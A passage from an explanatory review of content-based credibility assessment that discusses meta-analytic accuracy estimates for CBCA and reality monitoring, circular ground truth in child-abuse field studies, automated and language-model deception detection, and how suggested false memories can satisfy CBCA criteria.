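Participants have little at stake, so many experimenters offer a reward to those who seem credible. Steller argued that experiments should also involve the participant personally, be unpleasant and take away the participant's control, as sexual abuse does. Ethics limits how closely an experiment can reproduce these conditions.

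Researchers may report the difference in total scores between true and false statements, or the share of a rater's verdicts that were correct. They may also use discriminant analysis, a statistical procedure that finds the best weights for the criteria. These weights tend to fit the statements used to find them too closely, as the Maastricht experiment on SCAN showed. Of the 22 studies in the 2016 collection that used this procedure, only three corrected for the problem. Their average effect was 1.19, compared with 1.78 for the others, although three studies are too few to establish a difference.

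### Estimates before and after correction

Across all 56 studies, the average effect was g = 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.27. If the cut-off were halfway between the average scores for true and fabricated statements, raters would accept 69.7% of the true statements and 30.3% of the fabricated ones. To accept 99% of true statements, a court would have to accept about 90% of fabricated ones.

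The two methods did not differ reliably. Studies that used all 19 CBCA criteria found larger effects than studies that left some out. Individual effect sizes ranged from −0.25, slightly in the wrong direction, to 3.67, which would mean judging about 97% of statements correctly. The average is therefore a poor predictor of the result of a new experiment.

*Validity of content-based techniques to distinguish true and fabricated statements* (2019), a correction to the meta-analysis, reports that the original calculation included one unpublished study twice. Without the duplicate, g fell to 0.98. The correction also removed the odd finding that unpublished studies showed larger effects than published ones.

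Selective publication is a more serious worry. If many teams run small experiments on a method that barely works, a few will find large effects by luck, and if only those teams publish, the method will look strong. Oberlader and colleagues checked for this using trim and fill. This procedure assumes that results from small studies should scatter evenly around the average, so if weak results seem to be missing, it adds estimated ones and recalculates the average. One version found nothing missing, while another added 14 studies and lowered g to 0.58. They treat that figure as a lower limit because their collection already included unpublished work.

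Later simulations showed that if the set of studies is biased, the usual methods of meta-analysis can find an effect up to 100% of the time when none exists. Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues (2021), in *Validity of content-based techniques for credibility assessment*, therefore extended the collection to 71 studies and tried several ways of correcting for bias. The estimates ranged from no effect to a large one, according to Oberlader's (2019) thesis on the same reanalysis, *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment*.

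Only one correction method performed well under conditions that the team had specified in advance. It indicated moderate to large effects for CBCA and reality monitoring, but results varied too much between studies to give a precise figure. Setting the conditions beforehand made it harder for the team to choose a method because they liked its result, but the positive conclusion still depends on that one method.

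Amado and colleagues found an effect size of d = 0.56 in experiments that applied CBCA to children's statements. Studies of real cases gave a far larger effect, d = 2.71, but it is much less certain which statements in those cases were true. The table shows the accuracy implied by the experimental estimates, calculated as Φ(d/2).

| Set of studies | Effect size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CBCA and reality monitoring, 56 studies (2016) | 1.03 | 70% |
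| The same set without the duplicate (2019) | 0.98 | 69% |
| The 2016 set plus 14 estimated missing studies | 0.58 | 61% |
| Extended set of 71 studies, corrected for bias (2021) | Moderate to large (conventionally 0.5 to 0.8 or more) | 60% to 66% or more |
| CBCA with children, experiments only (2015) | 0.56 | 61% |

### Complications and the number of details

Quantity of details was among the strongest CBCA criteria in the meta-analysis by Amado and colleagues, but interviewers find it hard to use because they can't count every detail while listening and don't know how many an honest person should give. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, examined three cues that occur less often and are easier to notice. The examples in the table are made up, and a positive d means that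 truth tellers scored higher.

| Cue | Example | d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total details | Every new piece of information | 0.28 to 0.45 | 56% to 59% |
| Complications | "The card machine had frozen, so I had to go back up with cash" | 0.51 to 0.62 | 60% to 62% |
| Common knowledge details | "It was lunchtime, so people were eating sandwiches" | −0.40 to −0.46 | 58% to 59% |
| Self-handicapping strategies | "I can't describe him, because it was all so quick" | −0.37 to −0.50 | 57% to 60% |

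The ranges cover people's first accounts, the new information in their second accounts, and both together. A complication is anything that makes the speaker's situation more complex. The CBCA criterion covers only unexpected complications, but this definition also includes expected ones, such as a planned stop on the way to a holiday. The broader definition may help, since Amado and colleagues found only a small effect for the CBCA version.

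Self-handicapping strategies, which are excuses for not giving information, resemble the CBCA criterion of admitting lack of memory but are scored the opposite way. The woman in the café gets CBCA credit for saying she doesn't know where the man went, but if she adds that she was too upset to look, a coder using the newer scheme marks the excuse as a sign of lying.

All 14 studies used the coding scheme that Vrij and his team introduced in 2017, and the meta-analysis largely reviewed that team's own work. None of the studies used written statements. The advantage of complications over total details is also uncertain, because an earlier meta-analysis that Vrij and colleagues cite found a d of 0.55 for details in adults, which is within the range for complications.

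### Judging by detail alone

In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed that people should use only the best cue. In most of their nine studies, that meant rating how detailed a statement was.

In two of the studies, 338 people read handwritten alibis, half of them false, from the Dutch replication of the verifiability approach. Some readers judged honesty directly, others rated detail, and others rated how easily someone could check the account. The researchers averaged the ratings for each alibi, chose the best cut-off in one study and applied it to the other. They correctly classified 65% to 67% of the alibis using ratings of detail and 69% to 70% using ratings of checkability, but only 50% to 52% using judgements of honesty. Averaging cancels out some individual errors, so a single reader would probably do worse.

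The highest accuracy came from live interviews. Four interviewers rated 44 people's accounts from 0 to 10 for detail and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They were right about 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall, though the sample was small.

Verschuere and colleagues also compared detail alone with a set of four cues: detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Readers who used only detail were more accurate in both studies, by 59% to 54% in the first and by 66% to 59% in the second, where they had an explicit cut-off. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Readers who used detail with a cut-off were again more accurate than those who used the four cues, by 67% to 64.2%, but those who used detail without a cut-off were slightly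 less accurate, at 62.4%.

The cut-off may therefore matter more than ignoring the other cues. A score of 6 worked for students describing tasks the researchers had set, but real cases have no agreed cut-off. Verschuere and colleagues add that liars with more to lose may put extra details into their stories.

### Twenty-five years of automated detection

Software can weigh many more cues than a person can. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports describing 6,136 models, which are programs that classify statements as truthful or deceptive. They pooled the accuracy of 3,653 of these models, tested on 97 datasets. The average was 74.4% (confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), assuming equal numbers of true and deceptive statements. When one kind made up 90% of the statements, the estimated accuracy was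 83.6%, which is lower than the 90% a program would get by always guessing the more common kind.

Much of this research has little to do with witness statements, since 42% of the reports were about fake reviews and only 16% were about past experiences. A quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and paid online workers wrote the fakes. A model can score well on these collections by learning differences between travellers' and paid workers' writing that may have nothing to do with lying.

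Many reports had weak evidence of which statements were true. Only 36 (12.46%) used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video or accounts given after a mock crime. Another 38% told participants to lie or tell the truth but could not check what they wrote. About 26% inferred the truth from other evidence, such as court decisions or the impressions of human raters.

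Estimated accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher for unverifiable statements from instructed participants than for verifiable statements. It was 12.8% for statements with the least reliable labels, far below chance. Loconte and colleagues warn against giving that figure much weight, because nearly all of those labels came from online material and the analysis could not separate the effect of label reliability from the effect of the online source.

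Estimated accuracy was also higher for online experiments (80.5%) than for experiments conducted in person (62.0%), which are closer to the CBCA and reality monitoring studies. Larger online datasets may explain part of the gap, because they give a model more examples to learn from. Testing a model on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and researchers had done this for only 24% of the models.

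Newer techniques brought little improvement. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, scored 1.5 points higher than word counts and similar features. Language models such as BERT, which researchers usually train further on labelled statements, scored 3.5 points higher than simple statistical models. Large language models scored 1.2 points lower than the simple models, perhaps because researchers mostly gave them instructions without training them for the task. The review covers research up to the end of 2025, so it does not show how the stronger models of 2026 would perform.

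### The argument for a ceiling

Loconte and colleagues point out that different approaches have reached similar accuracy: 70% for hand-scored CBCA and reality monitoring, 71% for interviews that make lying mentally harder, and 74.4% for software. They infer a ceiling of 70% to 75%, which they expect to last as long as researchers keep using the same kinds of data.

The aggregation formula given earlier shows how accuracy could reach a ceiling. As the number of cues grows, the combined effect D approaches d/√r. If each cue has a d of 0.4 and any two correlate at 0.2, the limit is about 0.89, or 67% correct, however many cues the software adds. Higher accuracy would require stronger or less correlated cues.

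But the three figures agree less closely than they seem to. The 70% for hand scoring is the 2016 estimate before correction for selective publication. For the demanding interviews, Verschuere and colleagues cite a more recent meta-analysis that found 60%, or 55% after correction. Loconte and colleagues could not test their data for selective publication, because papers on software rarely report the statistics needed for such tests. Many individual models also score above 75%, which an average does not show.

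To refute the ceiling convincingly, a model would have to stay reliably above 75% accuracy with new people and new topics, not just score well again on the hotel reviews. That level corresponds to a d of about 1.35, well above even the uncorrected average for CBCA and reality monitoring. The test would have to use statements whose truth researchers had verified, and the model's developers would have to stop changing it before anyone collected those statements.

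Loconte and colleagues want researchers to build a large shared dataset in many languages and train a single model on all of it. If that model exceeded 75% accuracy, the limit would have come from research practice, as they suspect. But better data could also lower accuracy by removing shortcuts like those in the hotel reviews.

### Arguments that the writer does not believe

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) question whether deception leaves reliable traces in text. They define a statement as deceptive when it misrepresents what its author believes, whether or not the statement is true. Someone who thinks the Sun circles the Earth but writes that the Earth circles the Sun, to seem educated, is being deceptive even though the sentence is true.

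Participants wrote arguments in favour of given statements and reported their own beliefs. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement. The first set of arguments was in German. For later sets in German and English, participants reported their beliefs both before and after writing, in case arguing had changed their minds.

The usual linguistic cues had almost no relation to deception in any of the three collections. Models that did well on other datasets performed close to chance on these, and large language models tended to label most arguments truthful, apparently because they treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty. In other English datasets, some cues were weakly related to deception, but the cues differed from one dataset to another. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes probably came from quirks in how researchers collected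 the texts.

That is a plausible explanation for the hotel reviews, but the experiment does not test the Undeutsch hypothesis. A person arguing for a claim has no event to remember or invent, so there is no reason to expect a detail like the frozen card machine in a sincere argument but not in an insincere one. The participants were also arguing on request and had little to hide. However, the results count against a general style of lying that software could recognise in any text. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite cross-cultural studies that count against it, in which liars used "I" less often in individualistic cultures but more often in collectivistic ones.

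### Language models as judges of human statements

A language model can also read research on deception and try to apply it. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 statements, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and denials of cheating. They built a searchable library for each of seven theories, including the verifiability approach and Vrij's work on details and complications. For each statement, a program retrieved the six most relevant passages and gave them to the model along with its instructions. For comparison, the models also judged every statement with only a short description of the theory.

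The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them, about as often as unaided people. Of the seven theories, details and complications gave the highest accuracy, at 58.8%. The choice of theory had a much larger effect on how often the models judged statements truthful than on their accuracy. They judged 88.1% of statements truthful under truth-default theory, which holds that people are usually honest and usually believe each other, and 32.2% under the verifiability approach.

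This is probably because a short denial or an opinion about a friend contains few checkable details, whether or not it is honest. The models also had no labelled examples of how much detail to expect. Stronger models might do better, but if a police force gave one of these four the verifiability literature, the main effect would be that the model labelled more statements as lies.

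## Establishing the truth in studies of real cases

A field study of CBCA tests whether true statements from police or court files score higher than false ones. The researchers therefore need independent evidence of which statements are true. Real cases seldom provide it, because courts turn to credibility experts mostly when there is little other evidence. Vrij describes a field study of an American police interview method that reported 86% accuracy, excluding inconclusive verdicts. The researchers had incontrovertible evidence for only 2 of the 60 suspects, so the 86% figure is close to meaningless.

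### Substitutes for proof

Most researchers sort cases by signs that an allegation is probably true or probably false. Any of these signs can be wrong, and several depend on the statement being tested.

Even a confession, which seems the strongest evidence, can be false. If the owner of the bicycle shop admits the shove, he may be an innocent man who was worn down by questioning or who confessed in return for a lighter sentence. His confession can also depend on how well the boy tells his story, since detectives who believe the boy may press the owner harder and search longer for evidence. Some researchers count only confessions made before any plea bargaining, but these can still result from pressure during questioning.

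Convictions depend on the statement more directly, because the judge or jury has heard it. In the Spanish judgments described earlier, courts nearly always reached the verdict that fitted the psychologist's report. If the reports swayed those courts, a researcher who used the verdicts as ground truth would find the psychologists highly accurate even if they had guessed at random. An acquittal is weaker evidence than a conviction, because it may mean only that the prosecution lacked proof. A confession and a conviction are not independent evidence, because a confession makes a conviction much more likely.

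Medical findings do not depend on how a child describes events, but they rarely establish whether abuse occurred. The psychologist Kamala London (2005) notes in *Disclosure of CSA* that definitive medical evidence is missing or inconclusive in the vast majority of child sexual abuse cases. Fondling, for example, usually leaves no trace. London (2008) adds in *Review of the contemporary literature on how children report sexual abuse* that many children with no history of abuse show physical findings similar to those of abused children. Even clear medical evidence of abuse may not identify the abuser.

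A child who retracts an allegation may have lied, or may want the family to stop quarrelling. According to London (2007), some experts believe that many abused children deny the abuse or take back what they have said. If they are right, a researcher who treats retraction as a sign of lying will put true allegations in the false group. A child may also be more likely to withdraw a halting account that others disbelieve, and then the true-or-false label depends on the quality of the statement.

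A polygraph records heart rate, blood pressure and skin responses, and an innocent person who is afraid of not being believed may react as strongly as a guilty one. Vrij reports that most academics doubt anyone can devise an anxiety-based test that avoids this problem. A false allegation looks true when an innocent man fails the test, and a true one looks false when a calm offender passes.

Expert opinion is the most circular substitute for ground truth if the expert has read the statement. Steck and colleagues (2010) analysed 138 reports by court experts in Munich on sexual abuse allegations. Statements that the experts called credible contained 10.0 CBCA criteria on average, and the others contained 2.5. A cut-off of six criteria reproduced all but four of the experts' verdicts. The study examined how experts use the criteria and did not try to establish who had told the truth. If it had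 taken the verdicts as ground truth, CBCA would have seemed 97% accurate.

### A worked example of circular validation

The same error can arise without an expert, through the way police and courts handle cases. Suppose there are 200 allegations, 100 rich in detail and 100 poor in it. Half of each group are true, so the amount of detail does not help predict whether an allegation is true.

Now suppose that detectives work harder on the rich allegations. They obtain more confessions and the courts convict more often, so a researcher who later goes through the files labels 60% of the rich allegations as confirmed and 20% as doubtful, and leaves out 20% as unclear. The researcher labels 20% of the poor allegations as confirmed and 60% as doubtful, and again leaves out 20%.

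| Allegations | Labelled confirmed | Labelled doubtful | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rich (50 true, 50 false) | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 poor (50 true, 50 false) | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The researcher then tests whether richness predicts the label. It does in 120 of the 160 labelled cases (60 rich and confirmed, 60 poor and doubtful), or 75%, which is higher than the average for CBCA and reality monitoring in experiments. But if the label is unrelated to the truth among statements of similar richness, half of the allegations in every cell are true. Richness then correctly predicts whether an allegation is true in only 80 of the 160 cases, the number expected by chance.

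Hiding the labels from the people who score the statements would not remove this bias, because the richness of the statements had already influenced the labels before scoring began. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias either.

Bad labels can also make a useful method look weak. Suppose that true and false statements differ by d = 1.0, that every confirmed case is true, and that half of the "doubtful" cases are also true but no evidence turned up. If the chance of finding evidence doesn't depend on how rich the statement is, the observed difference falls to about 0.5, and the apparent accuracy falls from 69% to 60%.

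Such mixed groups are likely. *Erroneous concerns about child sexual abuse* (2000) cites American surveys in which investigators confirmed 41% to 53% of concerns, but concludes that erroneous concerns from children are uncommon. An unconfirmed report may therefore involve real abuse or an adult's mistaken worry rather than a lie by a child. Mixed groups reduce the result of a field study, while circular labels inflate it, and researchers can seldom tell from the files which problem is larger.

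### Field studies of child sexual abuse allegations

In the first well-known field study, Esplin, Boychuk and Raskin (1988) compared 20 confirmed allegations with 20 doubtful ones. The confirmed cases had a confession or physical evidence, and the doubtful ones mostly lacked such support. On the 38-point CBCA scale, the confirmed statements averaged 24.8 and the doubtful ones 3.6.

Reviewers applied much stricter standards to this kind of evidence in a 2024 systematic review, excluding 22 of the 36 field studies of CBCA they found, including a later report by Raskin and Esplin. Reasons for exclusion included using CBCA to decide which statements were true, using raters who knew whether the statements were true or had no training, and relying on police notes instead of verbatim transcripts. Of the remaining 14 studies, seven used criminal case files, and six of those concerned child sexual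 abuse.

Boychuk's 1991 dissertation covered 75 cases from Phoenix, Arizona, in three groups of 25. The first group had a confession, grossly abnormal medical findings and a criminal sanction. The second had a confession and a sanction. In the third, doubtful group, the accused had not confessed and had passed a polygraph test, there was no medical evidence, an expert thought abuse unlikely, and the court had dismissed the case. Boychuk combined the two confirmed groups, compared them with the doubtful group, and found clear differences on most criteria. However, the expert may have doubted the abuse, and the court may have dismissed the case, because the statement was poor.

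In *Criterion-based content analysis*, Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues (1997) studied 98 allegations by children aged 4 to 13 in Israel. One team used medical, physical and other independent evidence to rate how likely each event was to have happened, without access to the CBCA scores. Another team scored the transcripts on 14 criteria. The first team never counted missing medical evidence against a child. Plausible accounts contained 6.74 criteria on average and implausible ones 4.85. The difference was far smaller than in the earlier research, and Lamb and colleagues advised caution about using CBCA in court. Although the design was careful, 44 of the 98 ratings relied on a single kind of evidence and only 13 allegations counted as implausible.

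Craig and colleagues (1999) compared 35 confirmed and 13 doubtful cases from Salt Lake City. In nearly all the confirmed cases, the accused had confessed before any plea bargaining. In the doubtful cases, seven children had retracted their allegations and nine of the accused had passed a polygraph test. Seven of the doubtful cases also had medical evidence, which shows that evidence for and against an allegation can conflict. In some of these cases, the medical evidence had another explanation, such as consensual sex with someone of the same age who was not the suspect.

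Akehurst and colleagues (2011) used the strictest rules for classifying statements as false. They began with 176 cases from the police in central England. To call a statement true, they required at least three of five signs, including medical evidence, a film of the event, and support from a witness whom the child did not know. To call one fabricated, they needed evidence that the event could not have happened in the way or at the time the child described, such as security camera footage of the accused somewhere else. Only 21 true and 10 fabricated statements met these rules. One psychologist judged 84% of these 31 statements correctly and the other 81%, though they disagreed about seven.

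*Validity of Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) at trial in free-narrative interviews* (Roma, San Martini and colleagues, 2011) used 109 children's court testimonies selected from 487 cases in Italy. Welle and colleagues (2016) used 60 statements from the Geneva police, 40 confirmed and 20 unconfirmed. They weighed medical and physical evidence, witnesses, confessions, retractions and signs of coaching.

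The table gives the effect size for the total CBCA score in each study where it can be calculated. It also gives the accuracy implied by that effect size, assuming the labels are correct and the groups are the same size.

| Study | Confirmed or plausible | Doubtful, implausible or fabricated | g | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues, Israel | 76 | 13 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Craig and colleagues, United States | 35 | 13 | 0.59 | 62% |
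| Akehurst and colleagues, England | 21 | 10 | 0.85 | 66% |
| Roma and colleagues, Italy | 60 | 49 | 2.66 | 91% |
| Welle and colleagues, Switzerland | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 63% |

The way Roma and colleagues selected cases may explain much of why the Italian result stands out. After the early screening they had 158 convictions and 81 acquittals. They kept the 92 convictions with independent support, such as DNA, a witness or a recording, and dropped the other 66. None of the 81 acquittals had any such support. So a case without independent evidence could stay in the sample only if the court had not believed the child. Courts that have only a child's testimony probably disbelieve accounts with little detail more often, and the disbelieved accounts made up the unconfirmed group. Three experts who had not seen the testimonies also classified the cases, but they could not bring back the 66 convictions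 already dropped.

The other four effects average 0.73, or about 64% correct. With the Italian study included, the reviewers' average for the total score in child abuse cases is 1.08, or 71%, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.75 (58% to 81%). This average is still less than half the 2.71 that Amado and colleagues reported for real cases, which the reviewers consider far too optimistic. They also found a typing error in Boychuk's dissertation that may have inflated Amado and colleagues' average for one criterion, details characteristic of the offence. Boychuk's corrected effect for that criterion is 0.41, not 1.94.

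The reviewers conclude that most CBCA criteria distinguish true from false accounts in the field. The three exceptions are doubts about one's own story, self-deprecation and pardoning the perpetrator, which differed little or not at all between true and false accounts in the abuse cases. The reviewers also caution that these results do not mean that CBCA is accurate for individual statements.

### Older children and raters who know the case

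Older children usually give fuller accounts, so a confirmed group that happens to be older will score higher even if CBCA can't distinguish true statements from false ones. In the Salt Lake City cases, children aged 10 to 16 had total scores 1.11 standard deviations higher than younger children, almost twice the difference between confirmed and doubtful cases.

The confirmed children in the Italian study were 9.2 years old on average and the unconfirmed ones 7.8, a gap of 0.40 standard deviations. In Israel, age and CBCA score correlated at 0.40. If the same correlation held in Italy, the age gap would account for only about 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of the 2.66 difference in scores. In Geneva the confirmed children were also older, by 0.46 standard deviations, and the same calculation gives 0.18, more than a quarter of the effect. The Israeli result does not have this problem, because plausible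 and implausible allegations came from children of similar ages.

A rater who knows that a child's abuser went to prison may find more criteria in the child's statement. Such knowledge is a possible weakness of Hans-Udo Bender's 1987 study of German perjury cases, the only one of the seven file studies that did not concern child abuse. Bender compared 42 perjured statements with 53 credible ones, and more than half of the cases had a later confession or objective proof, such as a log of car journeys. The criteria separated the two groups well, but Bender apparently scored the statements alone and may have known the outcomes. Boychuk, by contrast, used two raters who did not know which group a case belonged to.

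An interviewer's knowledge of the case can also change the statement itself. *Controlling for Confirmation Bias in Child Sexual Abuse Interviews* (2021) points out that the prosecution usually oversees these interviews, which may encourage the interviewer to look for confirmation. An interviewer who already believes a child may be more patient and ask for more detail, and the child's account will then score higher, even if the raters know nothing about the case.

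### Events that leave their own record

Researchers can avoid circular labels by starting with a documented event, such as one recorded on film. If police seize a recording of an assault before interviewing the victim, proof of the assault does not depend on the quality of their description, and researchers can compare the account with the film detail by detail.

Films made by offenders can show that some allegations are true, but researchers need other evidence to show that an allegation is false, such as the camera footage that placed an accused person elsewhere in the English study. Offenders who film their crimes may also differ from other offenders. And if the interviewer has watched the film before the interview, leading questions can introduce its contents into the victim's account.

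Medical records can establish the truth about some other events. Niehaus (2001) compared 40 German children whose hospital records and parents confirmed that they had been in traffic accidents with 40 who made up an accident. The groups matched in age, sex and verbal ability. Trained raters correctly judged 67.5% of the true accounts and 77.5% of the invented ones. Untrained raters did as well on the true accounts but correctly judged only 50% of the invented ones. A small Austrian follow-up, with 10 real accidents and 29 invented ones, found no reliable difference on average across the criteria.

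These are quasi-experiments, in which a person's own history, not the researcher, decides who has had the experience. The 2024 review includes seven. In one, Wolf and Steller (1997) asked 15 mothers to describe giving birth, and asked 15 women who had never given birth to pretend they had, after giving them a week with information brochures. Wolf and Steller chose birth because, like abuse, it involves pain and loss of control. Their statistical procedure classified all 30 women correctly, which produced the largest effect in the meta-analysis by Oberlader and colleagues. But the procedure fitted 18 criteria to 30 people and was not tested on new statements, so the perfect score is not evidence of accuracy. The two raters' own judgments were correct for 80% and 93% of the women.

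Sporer (1998) found weaker results when 36 officer trainees described an overnight military exercise they had attended in the Scottish highlands and 36 others invented an account of one. Total scores differed by 0.78, but a rater who used CBCA judged only 59.7% of the accounts correctly, compared with 58.3% for two people without any training. She accepted 92% of the true accounts but detected 28% of the invented ones. Her training was brief, and because every CBCA criterion counts as a sign of truth, a rater who looks for them may become too ready to believe accounts.

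The total score had an average effect of 1.03 in the six soundest quasi-experiments, close to the 1.08 for abuse cases. The criteria that worked best in one group of studies also tended to work best in the other (r = 0.73). This agreement is the best evidence that the abuse results are not purely circular, because the truth in the quasi-experiments did not depend on anyone's reaction to the statement. However, the confidence interval for the quasi-experiments (0.21 to 1.85) is as wide as the one for abuse cases, and nobody in the quasi-experiments was risking a prison sentence or accusing a relative. The reviewers say that using CBCA for new kinds of cases, such as asylum claims or suspects' statements, would be premature and dangerous.

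### Error rates that an expert can give a court

In one experiment in *A true denial or a false confession?*, Wojciechowski, Gräns and Lidén (2018) had psychology students assess suspects' statements from 104 Polish criminal proceedings. Students with SVA training judged 60% correctly, but about 75% of the statements they assessed were true, so calling every statement true would have been more accurate. Students without training were right only 30% of the time, far below guessing, which suggests a fault in the procedure more than poor judgement.

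The Polish courts based their findings of fact on their own evaluations of the suspects' statements, so the labels of true and false partly reflected how convincing each statement was. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not objectively establish the truth. They also tested a newer technique whose criteria include whether a statement agrees with other evidence. In their Swedish experiment, researchers had used independent evidence to decide which statements were true, so true and false statements were almost certain to differ on that criterion. The newer technique was right about 70% of the time in both countries. Wojciechowski and colleagues conclude that an error rate of about 30% is too high for either method to serve as scientific evidence in criminal courts.

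Vrij comes to a similar view of CBCA, whose average accuracy of 71% in laboratory studies falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. One could argue that laboratory error rates carry over to real cases, because accuracy was similar across settings in Hartwig and Bond's *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), which pooled 144 samples and found that combinations of cues identified lies with nearly 70% accuracy. But their cues included voice and visible behaviour as well as content, and the truth is just as hard to establish in any sample from real investigations.

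An expert can therefore tell a court that CBCA scores misclassify roughly 30% to 40% of statements in experiments, and that the better field studies are compatible with a similar figure. These figures assume a cut-off score, which German experts may not use. The expert cannot give an error rate for the full SVA procedure in real cases, because Vrij describes that rate as unknown.

Even if the error rates were known, an expert could not work out how likely a particular witness is to be truthful without also knowing what proportion of allegations are true. The three experienced raters in Geneva accepted, on average, 85% of the confirmed statements and 52% of the unconfirmed ones. Suppose the confirmed statements were all true and the unconfirmed ones all false. If half of all allegations that reach such experts are true, then 62% of the statements they accept are true. If 90% are true, the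 figure is 94%. Finding out the actual proportion requires the same independent proof that the cases lack.

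## Sincere false memories and the limits of content criteria

Most research on content criteria compares true statements with deliberate lies. But people can also develop false memories without meaning to deceive, as Short and Bodner note in *Differentiating accounts of actual, suggested and fabricated childhood events*. The error rates for lies may not apply to these memories.

### How suggestion becomes a memory

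Misleading information can change one detail of a real memory. In *The history of an idea*, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) describe a 1974 experiment in which people watched a film of a car accident. Some were then asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, the "smashed" group was more likely to remember broken glass, although the film showed none.

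Suggestion can also create a memory of a whole event. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes a model by Hyman and Kleinknecht with three conditions: the person accepts that the event is plausible, constructs a story or mental picture of it, and then mistakes the result for a memory of something that happened.

Suppose the boy in the bicycle shop hit his elbow by accident, and his mother asks him every evening whether the owner did it. The owner had been angry about the till, so a shove seems plausible. The boy tries to picture it, filling in the bell, the pump stand and the owner's voice from his real memories of the shop. After a week the picture comes to mind easily and in detail. He has forgotten that he first imagined it at the kitchen table, and he takes it for a memory of that Saturday, partly because people use sensory detail to judge where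 a memory came from.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 students four stories about their own childhoods and told them that a relative had supplied them all. One of the stories, about getting lost in a shopping mall at about age five, was invented. After two interviews, about a quarter of the students remembered all or part of it. Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people in 2023 and classified 35% as having a false memory, usually a partial one. By their own account, only 14% of the participants remembered the event, and another 52% believed it had happened but did not remember it.

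Repeated questioning increases the share of people who recall a false event. In an experiment by Hyman and colleagues, nobody recalled the false event at the first interview, 17.6% did at the second and 25.4% did at the third. Loftus and colleagues cite an analysis of eight experiments in which the overall rate was around 30%.

Andrews and Brewin dispute these rates. They recoded the 2023 transcripts and found that people with supposed false memories recalled on average fewer than two of the story's six core details. About half described a similar event that might really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. According to Drouin and colleagues, Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate could be as low as 4%. Loftus and others reply that people build false memories partly out of real ones, so real details are to be expected.

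The dispute matters a great deal for estimates of how often false memories occur, but less for content analysis. On either view, an account of an event that did not happen as described can contain details from real experience, and raters credit those details. A forgotten real event can't explain every case. In one experiment, 16% of participants came to remember shaking hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland, which could not have happened because he is not a Disney character.

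### Why the account can meet the criteria

Neither argument behind CBCA applies to the boy with the false memory. He describes a picture that comes to mind, much as a truthful witness would, and he has no reason to hide his uncertainty or the tenner he borrowed.

*Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events* (Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues, 2009) tested CBCA on memories of this kind. In an earlier study, Lindsay and colleagues had falsely told 45 adults that in first or second grade they had put Slime, a toy gel, in their teacher's desk. The researchers classed 21 of them as having developed a full memory of the prank and seven a partial one, meaning images without a sense of remembering. For the 2009 paper, two raters with experience of CBCA in real legal cases scored each person's account of the prank and of a true school event.

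The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 2, for the 21 people with full memories. The explanations in the second column follow from the account of false memory above, and the experiment did not test them separately.

| Criterion | How a false memory can meet it | True | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logical structure | The speaker has pictured a connected scene | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| 2. Unstructured production | Images come to mind out of order | 1.26 | 1.21 |
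| 3. Quantity of details | Each attempt to remember adds more | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| 4. Contextual embedding | The real school supplies the setting | 1.31 | 1.07 |
| 5. Descriptions of interactions | The imagined teacher reacts | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6. Reproduction of conversation | The speaker "hears" what the teacher would have said | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| 7. Unexpected complications | Only if the speaker imagines or borrows one | 0.19 | 0.02 |
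| 8. Unusual details | Only if the speaker imagines or borrows one | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 9. Superfluous details | Memories of the real classroom intrude | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 11. Related external associations | Other dealings with the teacher were real | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 12. Own mental state | Imagining the scene produces feelings | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 13. Another person's mental state | The speaker imagines the teacher's anger | 0.81 | 1.09 |
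| 14. Spontaneous corrections | The speaker isn't trying to look consistent | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 15. Admitting lack of memory | The memory has gaps, and the speaker says so | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| 16. Raising doubts | The speaker may really have doubts | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Details misunderstood (criterion 10) never appeared, and the raters did not score self-deprecation or pardoning because those criteria did not suit these events. In a criminal case, a witness with a false memory would have no more reason than a truthful one to leave out self-blame or favorable remarks about the accused.

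The true accounts scored 13.6 out of a possible 32, and the suggested ones scored 12.8. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, so a cut-off score could classify about 54% of accounts correctly. Only three criteria were reliably more common in the true accounts: quantity of details, contextual embedding and related associations. Even those differences may be overstated, because the true events were about two years more recent than the supposed prank. Doubts and admissions of poor memory were slightly more common in the suggested accounts, although CBCA raters count both as signs of truth.

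Among the seven people with partial memories, the gap in total scores was much wider, 12.5 against 7.9. CBCA may therefore work better while a false memory is still vague, although seven people are too few to show this.

### True, suggested and invented accounts of the same kind of event

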